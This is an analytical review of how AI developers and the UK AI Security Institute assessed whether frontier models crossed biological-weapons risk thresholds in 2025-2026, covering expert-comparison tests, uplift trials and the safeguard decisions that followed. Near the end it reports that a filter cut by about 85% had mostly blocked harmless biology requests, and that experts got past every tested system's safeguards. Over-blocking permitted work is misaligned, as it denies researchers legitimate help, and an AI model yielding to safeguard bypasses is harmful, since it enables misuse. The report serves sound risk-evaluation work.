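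If the model scores X or more, premise 2 is false and the argument no longer works, but this doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold. Showing that would require a different premise, that *every* model scoring at least X would enable someone to cause the harm. Similarly, a driver must be able to read road signs to be ready for a driving test, but that alone isn't enough. When a model passed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, Anthropic's policy accordingly called for tests of the full threshold and progress towards ASL-3 security, without treating the threshold as crossed.

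Some made-up numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose testers start with a 20% suspicion that a model is over the threshold. Models over it pass the proxy test 98% of the time, and models under it pass half the time. After a fail, the chance that the model is over the threshold is:

(0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 1%

After a pass, it is:

(0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

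A model that fails the test is almost certainly under the threshold, but one that passes is still more likely to be under it than over it. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. If 95% of them do, a model that passes has about a 21% chance of being over the threshold, almost the same as before the test. The test can then no longer clear new models or show that they are dangerous. This is a large part of why developers so often reported in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

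Developers can replace an exhausted test with a harder one, but this makes premise 1 less secure. It may be obvious that a would-be attacker needs a model with basic knowledge of virology, but it is much less obvious that the model must match a specialist. A student can learn a lot from a tutor who would do worse than the average PhD, so a developer that set X at 38%, the experts' score on the biology questions in AISI's study, might miss a dangerous model. In the example above, if only 70% of models over the threshold passed the test, a model that failed would still have a 13% chance of being dangerous.

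Averages can also undermine premise 1, because an attacker may need help with only one difficult step, and a model could be excellent at that step while scoring below X overall. OpenAI tests information about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and would detect such a strength if it looked at each stage separately. The attacker may also take a route that the testers never considered. Anthropic required a compelling case that it had left out no scenario carrying a substantial share of the risk. This is probably the hardest requirement in its policy to satisfy, because it means proving that nobody has overlooked anything important.

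Outsiders can rarely check premise 1 from the frameworks alone, because they don't include X. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, points out that that version contains no details of the capability tests. The companies publish some of these details when they release a model.

Premise 2 depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what users may eventually get from a model. AISI found that better scaffolding alone added nearly ten percentage points on its cyber tests. If X is 50%, a gain of that size would take a model that scores 44% past it. The developer therefore needs a margin that allows for better methods as well as sampling error.

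Several thresholds also have two parts joined by "or". A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cyber if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets *or* automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI can conclude that a model has reached the threshold by establishing either part, but it has to rule out both to conclude that the model hasn't. If OpenAI has a 5% chance of being wrong each time it rules out a part, the chance that it is wrong about at least one could be as high as 10%.

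When tests no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to rely more on judgement. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Such a conclusion may well be right, but it is much harder for anyone else to check than a test score below a set cutoff.

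### Why a trend does not settle a threshold

A capability trend measures how well successive models do certain tasks. A threshold conclusion is closer to a prediction of how much more harm people could do with a particular model. Task performance can rise steeply with little change in the predicted harm, but a small change in performance can sometimes make a large difference to it.

For the virus-protocol study, assume again that 20% of people with only the internet could write a feasible protocol, compared with 54% of those with a model. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that someone with a feasible protocol has a 5% chance of completing everything else an attack requires, and that someone without one has no chance. The overall chance of success then rises from 1% (0.2 × 0.05) to 2.7% (0.54 × 0.05), so a gain of 34 percentage points on the test becomes a gain of 1.7 points in the outcome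 the threshold is about.

Ten attempts would now produce 0.27 successful attacks on average, up from 0.1, and each successful attack could kill thousands of people. The model might also increase the number of attempts, which a test of skill cannot measure. Anthropic's main stated reason for caring about CBRN-3 is the number of people who could cause such damage. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm, but none of the three companies states how much more likely such harm must become before a model reaches the threshold. Two people could therefore agree on every number here and still disagree about whether the model had reached it.

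In cybersecurity, the harm also depends on what defenders do. If they use the same models to find and fix flaws first, attackers could become more skilled but do less damage for a while. Google DeepMind acknowledged the general problem in February 2025, writing that it was unclear how far its CCLs would translate into real-world harm.

Some AI research thresholds concern the pace of research rather than performance on tasks. Google DeepMind may use internal information about how quickly its research is moving to decide whether AI has accelerated it. A longer time horizon on METR's software tasks makes such an acceleration more plausible, but an outsider who knew every model's horizon still couldn't tell from that alone whether Google had crossed its threshold.

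Trends are more useful for deciding when to test again. Suppose a developer worries about models that can complete eight-hour cyber tasks, and tests every six months. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.68, between tests. The developer should set its alert at about 4.8 hours (8 ÷ 1.68). Because AISI's eight months is an upper bound on the doubling time, the alert should be lower. With a doubling time of four months, it would have to be about 2.8 hours.

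## Biology: how models scored against experts

The official findings on biology come mainly from tests that compared the scores of AI models and people with PhDs on the same problems. Nobody in these tests carried out an experiment with a model's help. The tests measure the knowledge in a model's written answers, which is only indirect evidence about whether the model could contribute to the harm that developers' thresholds cover.

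Evaluators avoid testing weapons work directly, partly for legal reasons. In the February 2026 edition of the International Report, Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who directly studied AI help with weapons could breach national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. AISI's tests range from written questions, which are the furthest from laboratory work, to photographs of failed experiments.

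### Open-ended questions

In May 2024, AISI (2024) published results for five models on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions written by experts. The experts who set the human baseline could search the web and had up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three of the five models did about as well as these experts. One model beat them on some topics, but all five were worse than the experts at writing code for laboratory robots.

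The Trends Report uses more than 280 biology questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the institute writes such questions. The institute prefers open questions to multiple choice because a model can answer multiple-choice questions by elimination. The writers try to phrase each question as a real user would and to avoid anything that a simple web search would answer. People or AI systems then attempt the questions, and the writers revise any that prove hard to mark, usually over two or three rounds. Answers are typically 100 to 400 words long and can earn partial credit.

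A language model marks the answers. When AISI tests a substantially new model, it typically has experts mark 50 of the answers too. It measures agreement between the two sets of marks with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Its finished question sets usually score 0.75 to 0.90. AISI also compares how experts and the marking model mark answers from people and from different AI systems, and it had found no sign that a marking model favoured its own answers.

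Experts scored 38% on the biology set. Models were well below that in 2022, passed it in the first quarter of 2024, and had reached about 61% by 2025. AISI accepted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent to a PhD, so the experts may include people who rarely work in a laboratory.

This result is good evidence that models can apply biological knowledge across many fields, probably more widely than one specialist can. It is weaker evidence about any particular dangerous task. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink), which sets out AISI's method for testing protocols, points out that an average over all of biology can hide an area where a model is especially capable. The average could also hide a serious gap.

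### Designing DNA on a computer

A plasmid is a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. To design one on a computer, a scientist has to find the right DNA sequences, join them in the right order and save the result as a text file. AISI gave models web search and biology software and tested how well they could design plasmids.

AISI tested models on finding sequences at two levels of difficulty. The best models retrieved every sequence correctly when AISI supplied the database keys. They did less well when they had to work out which sequences they needed and where to find them, but they were still improving at this in 2025.

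Models struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example joining the sequences in the wrong order. This is the clearest failure among AISI's biology results, although AISI gives no expert score for comparison. AISI still expects that AI help might shorten plasmid design from weeks to days. A trained biologist who corrected the order would still save the time spent searching, but someone without that training might never notice the mistake.

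Newer models do much better at related work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with biologists who had at least two years of programming experience. The biologists had up to five hours for each task. They averaged 33% at designing short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, while Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in all ten runs. They averaged 20% at writing code for a laboratory robot, a task that AISI's five models had failed in 2024, while two models got a perfect score in every run. The models were weakest on a task with no published method, and several refused to attempt it because of its potential for misuse.

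These results make the failures of 2025 a poor reason for confidence about current models. But they don't prove that a 2026 model would pass AISI's plasmid test, because the tasks were different.

### Writing laboratory protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and an expert may need several hours to write one. For its protocol tests, AISI chose tasks that require many linked decisions and some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab. The models' answers to these tasks are about ten times as long as their answers to the short questions. In some runs, AISI asked the model to revise its first attempt, or had a second copy of the model criticise that attempt. Depending on the run, the model could consult nothing, the web, or a set of papers that experts had chosen.

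The marking scheme is cumulative, so a protocol scores 6 out of 10 only if it meets every requirement for scores 1 to 5 and the extra requirements for 6. The marking model stops at the first score whose requirements aren't all met. A protocol that misses any requirement for scores 1 to 5 therefore falls below the pass mark of 5, however good the rest of it is.

Pencharz and colleagues published one example in full, which asked models to explain how to modify petunias to resist a pesticide. The marking model rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then re-marked a small sample of the answers that had passed, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of that sample. A common reason was that an answer described a component only in general terms when the marking scheme required its name.

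If the sample was representative of o1-preview's answers and 70% of them dropped below the pass mark, the share of feasible protocols would fall from 86% to about 26% (0.86 × 0.3). The real correction is probably smaller, since an answer can lose marks and still pass. Pencharz and colleagues also questioned whether naming the component would affect someone's chance of success.

For the Trends Report, AISI tested models on one protocol-writing task each from bacteriology, virology and chemistry. It found that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and says they now outperform PhD-level experts. The report does not give the experts' marks out of ten, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The late 2024 date is also somewhat uncertain, because a model did the marking, and if it was too lenient, the true date is later. AISI's automatic marks correlated strongly with experts' marks,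 but only after several rounds of revision, and little of that work can be reused for other tasks.

### Troubleshooting with text and images

Pencharz and colleagues thought it unclear whether a model that writes good protocols would be much help in a laboratory, because writing a protocol involves no trial and error and real experiments often fail the first time. A model that can work out what went wrong is closer to what a struggling experimenter needs.

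AISI's troubleshooting questions are a subset of its larger question sets. A model first beat the experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by the time of the Trends Report every frontier model that AISI tested did. On the biology troubleshooting questions, the best model scored about 84%, compared with 44% for the experts. No model scored much above 61% on the whole biology set, so the best troubleshooter must have done considerably worse on the other biology questions. The models' lead was therefore largest on troubleshooting, which is the closest to practical work.

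OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers tests of two models that anyone can download, reports a very different result. OpenAI gave 108 questions about errors introduced into published protocols to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower, including the best one, o3.

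The two organisations used different questions and different experts, and AISI's results include models released up to October 2025, about two months after OpenAI's document. AISI also tunes its prompts for each model. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most. The conflicting results show that a model can beat experts on one troubleshooting test and lose to them on another, so AISI's finding may not apply to laboratory advice in general.

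AISI also tested whether models could interpret images. Each question included a picture and was written the way a novice following a protocol would ask for help, for example with identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three groups of questions, two from bacteriology and one from virology.

Until 2025, AISI found the models' advice far worse than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could offer. In the second quarter of that year, a model beat the experts for the first time, in two of the three groups. This is the most recent and least complete case AISI reports of a model overtaking experts. It may also be the most relevant to thresholds about novices, because a beginner who can't describe a problem in technical language can still photograph it.

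### The virology study and the International Report's chart

The best-known result of this kind comes from outside AISI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The study used the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

The 94% is the share of experts o3 outscored, not the share of questions it answered correctly. OpenAI ran its own version of the test, with 350 SecureBio questions that it had kept out of training, and reports an average human score of 40%. All the models in its comparison beat that average. With a human average this low, a model could outscore nearly every expert and still get many questions wrong. Someone relying on such a model would get better advice than most of the experts gave in the test, but also a good deal of bad advice.

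The study matters mainly for the kind of knowledge it tested. Bengio and colleagues noted in their October 2025 update that the questions drew on knowledge virologists consider rare, and in the February 2026 edition they cited the study as evidence that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Specialists had long treated tacit knowledge as a barrier that written information could not remove, so even partial success weakens a common reason for reassurance.

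The February edition also charts the best model scores over time, as a percentage of expert scores, on several tests that resemble steps in making biological or chemical weapons. By 2025 the best models scored close to or above the expert level on a range of these tests. All the data came from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The companies' reports are hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined those on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included some version of SecureBio's virology test. Google's report gave confidence intervals for Gemini's score, while the other two had no labelled intervals. But Google's left out the human baseline, so readers of that report alone could not tell whether the model had beaten the experts.

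AISI wrote its own questions, kept them private and ran the tests itself, so its results are a useful check on the companies' figures. The two are broadly consistent. The results charted in the International Report are less independent of one another, because several companies used tests from the same supplier.

### How the International Report's wording changed

The International Report described these abilities three times in just over a year. The table shows the wording of each finding, the conclusion about its practical effect, and the main evidence.

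| Edition | What models can do | What this means in practice | Main evidence on models' ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Write instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD" | "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" | OpenAI's tests of o1 |
| October 2025 update | Troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of tested experts | Models "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", on "limited and contested" evidence | The virology study and companies' tests of newer models |
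| February 2026 | "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" | "substantial uncertainty" about the effect on risk | The virology study and results from three companies on several tests |

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report already made a strong claim about models' ability in biology, based on OpenAI's finding that evaluators rated o1's plans above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. Evaluators preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. It found errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy, up from 57%. But these results came from one company's tests of one new model, which also tended to leave out crucial safety information, such as when an experiment would produce something explosive. Nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work with a model's instructions.

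The October update reads as more cautious in places, even though the models had improved. Its phrase "could soon assist" refers to the near future, and the update notes that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication. By February 2026, more models had reached expert level on more tests, which allowed a broader claim about ability.

Their judgement of the risk changed much less, and the February edition still lists how ability translates into risk as the main gap in the evidence. The Trends Report came out too late to influence the February wording.

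### Why the experts scored so low

Experts averaged between 38% and 64% on AISI's biology question tests. That seems low for people with PhDs, and could mean that the questions were ambiguous or badly marked. If so, models that beat the experts might just have been better at guessing the expected answers.

The models' scores limit how much of the experts' shortfall faulty questions can explain. On the biology troubleshooting questions, the best model earned about 84% of the marks, so at least that share must have been obtainable. Faulty questions could therefore explain at most about 16 of the 56 percentage points that the experts lost. On the full biology set, where the best model scored 61%, they could explain up to 39 of the 62 points lost. This assumes that the model deserved its marks, but a model that covers several possible answers in a long reply might gain some that it didn't deserve.

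The experts may also have had less reason to try hard. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when they paid people for each answer, with a bonus for correct ones, some gave short, wrong answers to difficult questions and moved on. AISI now asks colleagues to look for ways to exploit its payment schemes before large experiments. It does not say how it paid the people behind the Trends Report's baselines.

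The models were probably also better prepared than the experts. AISI adjusts its prompts to maximise each model's performance, and these can include worked examples of good answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen mention no similar coaching for the experts, so some of the models' lead could come from better exam technique.

The experts also scored low partly because biology is a large subject and each of them worked alone. In OpenAI's test of protocol errors, the median scientist scored 42%, but the scientists' consensus answers scored 54%. If pooling answers added the same 12 points on AISI's biology set, the experts would reach 50%, still below the best model's 61%. The *ABC-Bench* tasks required both biology and programming, and the biologists made mistakes in both. Their averages were low partly because few people are good at both, which is also why a model with both skills could be useful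 to someone who has neither.

These problems make the size of the models' lead uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it on AISI's tests, where models went from well below the experts to well above them on the same kind of questions. Comparing studies is even harder because "expert" can mean different things. Bengio and colleagues noted in January 2025 that it could refer to anyone with a relevant PhD or only to people with decades of experience.

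### What the laboratory checks can establish

The other main objection is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that a written answer cannot show, and a better expert baseline would not address this. The AI Security Institute accepts the objection, describing knowledge alone as far from sufficient in its summary of the Trends Report.

A protocol could get a high mark from a marking model and still fail in the laboratory because of an error that the model didn't detect and the writers of the marking scheme hadn't noticed. AISI therefore provides useful evidence by reporting laboratory checks of selected protocols. The ones that worked show that at least some of the high marks were deserved, but the success rate is unknown because AISI doesn't report the number of trials. It also doesn't report who did the work. A protocol that works for a skilled scientist, who can fill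 in a missing detail without thinking about it, might fail for a beginner.

In their own laboratory trial, Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write code for a robot that would join pieces of DNA using a commercial kit. A human assistant told the model what was in each container and sent it photographs of the robot's work surface. When the code produced an error message, the assistant sent the message to the model so it could fix the code. All three attempts succeeded, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correct.

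Three successes are encouraging but don't show that the method is reliable. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The procedure was also routine, and the kit's manufacturer supplied instructions. The trial still slightly weakens the objection about manual skill, because the robot moved liquids that a person would normally measure out by hand. It did not test whether someone without training could set up the robot or follow a model's instructions at an ordinary laboratory bench.

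## Biology: whether people gained, and what developers decided

A model can outscore biologists on written questions and still be of little use to a beginner, so uplift studies test whether a model helps people. Their results seem to conflict. People with a 2025 model wrote much better plans than people without one, but in the largest laboratory trial they completed the core tasks no more often. Between May and August 2025, months before that trial's results came out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to decide how to protect their new models.

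### Studies of written plans

The earliest public studies found small effects or none. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared attack plans from teams with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In the same month, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Average accuracy was higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies used models that were out of date by 2025.

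The AI Security Institute found a much larger effect in its virus-protocol study, where a frontier model raised non-scientists' odds of writing a feasible protocol 4.7-fold (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not give the number of participants, but if this is a 95% interval and each person wrote one protocol, an interval this narrow would require at least 130 or so people in each of two equal groups. That would make the study larger than any other in this section.

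Anthropic ran a smaller trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. In its system card, a published report on the model's tests, Anthropic reports average marks of 25% for the internet group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each Claude group's average by the internet group's, which gives 2.53 times for Opus 4.

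Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was narrowly within the acceptable range. Its users averaged 63% and the internet group 25%, so an average of 70% would have reached the 2.8 limit. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the uplift has a standard error of about 0.5, so the true figure could easily have been above 2.8.

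This trial could help to clear a model, but it could not have shown the level of uplift that Anthropic considered a significant added risk. Perfect plans would have scored 100%, which is only four times the internet group's score and below that level.

Claude Opus 4 helped people get more of the plan right, but every participant still made critical failures. If Deloitte had counted only plans without such failures, much as AISI counted feasible protocols, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

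Few developers ran such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. It evidently omits OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because that study tested a much older model.

### The trial in a real laboratory

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also studied hands-on laboratory work, known as wet-lab work. It reports that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who consulted the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no success rates and no results for people without a model, so some of the novices might have succeeded anyway. The link between use and success doesn't show that the model's advice caused the success, because people who are keen to succeed may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

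A randomised trial can separate these explanations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest one so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

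The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and, before being randomly assigned to two groups, a four-hour course on using language models. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

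The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus to represent steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

So few people succeeded in either group that a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they actually saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a reader had thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect at all were equally likely. A doubling would have gone undetected 64% of the time, and no effect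 would have produced a non-significant result about 95% of the time. After the trial, the chance of a doubling is:

(0.5 × 0.64) ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The result should therefore make a large effect seem considerably less likely, but it hardly changes how likely a moderate one seems.

The secondary results slightly favoured people with models, who did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models. They also finished that task about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

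The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers compared the groups on four tasks. If there were no real effects, four independent tests with a 5% cutoff would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Excluding dropouts also weakens the protection of random assignment, although the groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12).

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group had completed the step. The 21 results are not independent, because someone who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the later ones. After seeing the low completion rates, they added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to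 2.62.

The participants' chat logs help explain why the gain was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, so they did not use the models' ability to interpret images, which AISI had measured that same year. Heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so the study does not support the link between heavier use and success that AISI reported.

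### How all the results can be true

If AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 had held in Hong and colleagues' lab study, about 19 people in the model group would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The internet group's odds of completing them were about 0.07, and multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.33, or a success rate of 25%. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and tasks, but it suggests that people lose much of the advantage they have on paper when they try to do the lab work.

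One reason is that a difficult step can cancel out the help that a model gives with an easier one. Suppose the gain in growing cells was real, and 12% of those who grew cells in each group went on to finish the remaining core tasks. Then 6.6% of the internet group would complete everything (0.553 × 0.12), compared with 8.3% of the model group (0.688 × 0.12). In a group of 77 people, that difference is about one extra success, which a trial of this size could not detect.

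The choice of measure has a similar effect. Deloitte gave partial marks, so Anthropic could see a large difference between groups of about ten people even though nobody produced a sound plan. Hong and colleagues mainly measured completion and needed far more people to detect a difference. They also found a modest advantage when they counted intermediate steps.

The age of the models explains the gap between the 2024 and 2025 studies better than it explains the disagreement among the 2025 studies. Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series from the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, all without the separate programs that block dangerous answers. The trial's results are therefore unusually direct evidence about the models that worried developers.

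These results are much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Wrong DNA sequences held people back in the trial, but Liu and colleagues have since found that Claude Opus 4.6 designs short pieces of DNA perfectly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case even for 2025, because novices may become better at using models and developers may connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. But the trial made the work easier in one respect, by supplying the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

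### What the developers decided in 2025

None of the three companies announced that summer that a model had crossed a biology threshold, but their conclusions took different forms.

| Model | Release in 2025 | The developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its first threshold, CBRN-3, and applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It did rule out the higher threshold. |
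| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July | OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached the early warning alert for its first CBRN threshold. It did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. |
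| GPT-5 | 7 August | OpenAI treated the version that reasons before answering as High, on the same precautionary grounds as ChatGPT Agent. |

OpenAI's wording is the easiest to misreport, because "treated as High" is easily shortened to "High". Anthropic's label has the same problem. At the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's chief scientist told a reporter that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists make biological weapons (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). That "might" matches the system card, where Anthropic wrote that the trial result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

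Anthropic's decision also depended on several other tests, which gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| SecureBio's virology test | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
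| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Four public sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The 83% is the only result here above a level that Anthropic had said would indicate the model had reached the threshold. It is a generous measure because it counts the best of five attempts at one task, and Anthropic wrote only that it was more concerned after seeing the model's performance on the two tasks. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the human marking of that test unreliable. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but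 also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average on the virology test, and Anthropic had released it with ordinary ASL-2 protections. So a score above the experts, which is what AISI mostly reports for biology, had not been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. With Claude Opus 4, the planning trial and the long tasks, which were closer to the threshold's wording, no longer showed the model to be comfortably below the threshold.

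### Whether the safeguards were warranted

AISI found that people without training planned better with a model's help, and developers decided they could no longer rule out that their newest models had crossed a risk threshold. Neither the results nor the decisions showed that a model had crossed one.

The argument for acting anyway depends on what Anthropic could have known in May 2025. It had a result just below its own limit, from a trial with about ten people per group, and no large laboratory study. Hong and colleagues published such a study nine months later. If Anthropic had used weaker protections while it waited, and the study's result had been alarming, attackers would have had nine months to use the less protected model. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its servers, but it can't take back advice the model has already given or weights that someone has stolen.

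Anthropic had also promised to act on this kind of uncertainty. It called the protections a "precautionary and provisional action" in its announcement, a phrase Ho and Berg (2025) quote at the start of their review of such tests, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. If a company says in advance that it will apply stronger protections when it can't rule out a risk, and then does so, outsiders have some reason to believe its other promises.

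Critics can answer that the evidence was thin even for a precaution. Nobody in Anthropic's trial produced a plan without critical failures, and the measured uplift was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic also described written trials as substantially weaker proxies for real attacks. Specialists and skilled forecasters probably overestimated the danger in 2025 too. They expected 27% of the model group in the laboratory trial to complete the core tasks, five times the share that did.

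The top of Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task, 2.62 times, is also below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But an attacker has to complete many tasks, and gains can multiply across them. Three independent tasks with an uplift of 1.42 times each would give an overall uplift of 2.9 times (1.42³), slightly above the limit. Whether gains multiply like this is one of the main uncertainties in the dispute. They apparently didn't in the trial, since the researchers' pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32 times.

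Safeguards also hinder people doing legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter mostly stopped harmless requests. The protections on Claude Opus 4 probably hindered legitimate work less, since Anthropic describes them as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks.

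It is also unclear how much protection the safeguards provided. The AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the expert effort needed to get past them rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That increase protects much more against a casual attacker than against a patient, skilled team. The first biology thresholds mainly concern people without specialist skills, so the safeguards were at least strongest against the group those thresholds cover.

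In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This makes the concern about misuse less hypothetical, but it doesn't settle whether the 2025 decisions were right, because these users were scientists, not novices, and their work may have had a purpose other than weapons.

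The precaution seems reasonable given the evidence available in May 2025. The trial result was too close to the limit and too imprecise to justify treating Claude Opus 4 like its predecessors. The critics have a stronger case about later models. If developers apply safeguards whenever their tests can't rule out a risk, and the tests have become too easy to rule anything out, every new model will get the safeguards whatever its real effect on novices. In that case, only studies of people can show whether the restrictions are still worthwhile.

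### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses a lower threshold called CB-1, for abilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one called CB-2, for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. As in 2025, Anthropic can apply protections without proving that a model is dangerous, but it now presents the lower level as routine and concentrates on the higher one.

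OpenAI had said only that it was treating ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High capability in the biological and chemical domain. It later made a firmer claim about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model it trained from its general model GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the model's results in that domain "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. This claim is still about the model's performance in OpenAI's evaluations, not about what novices have achieved with it.

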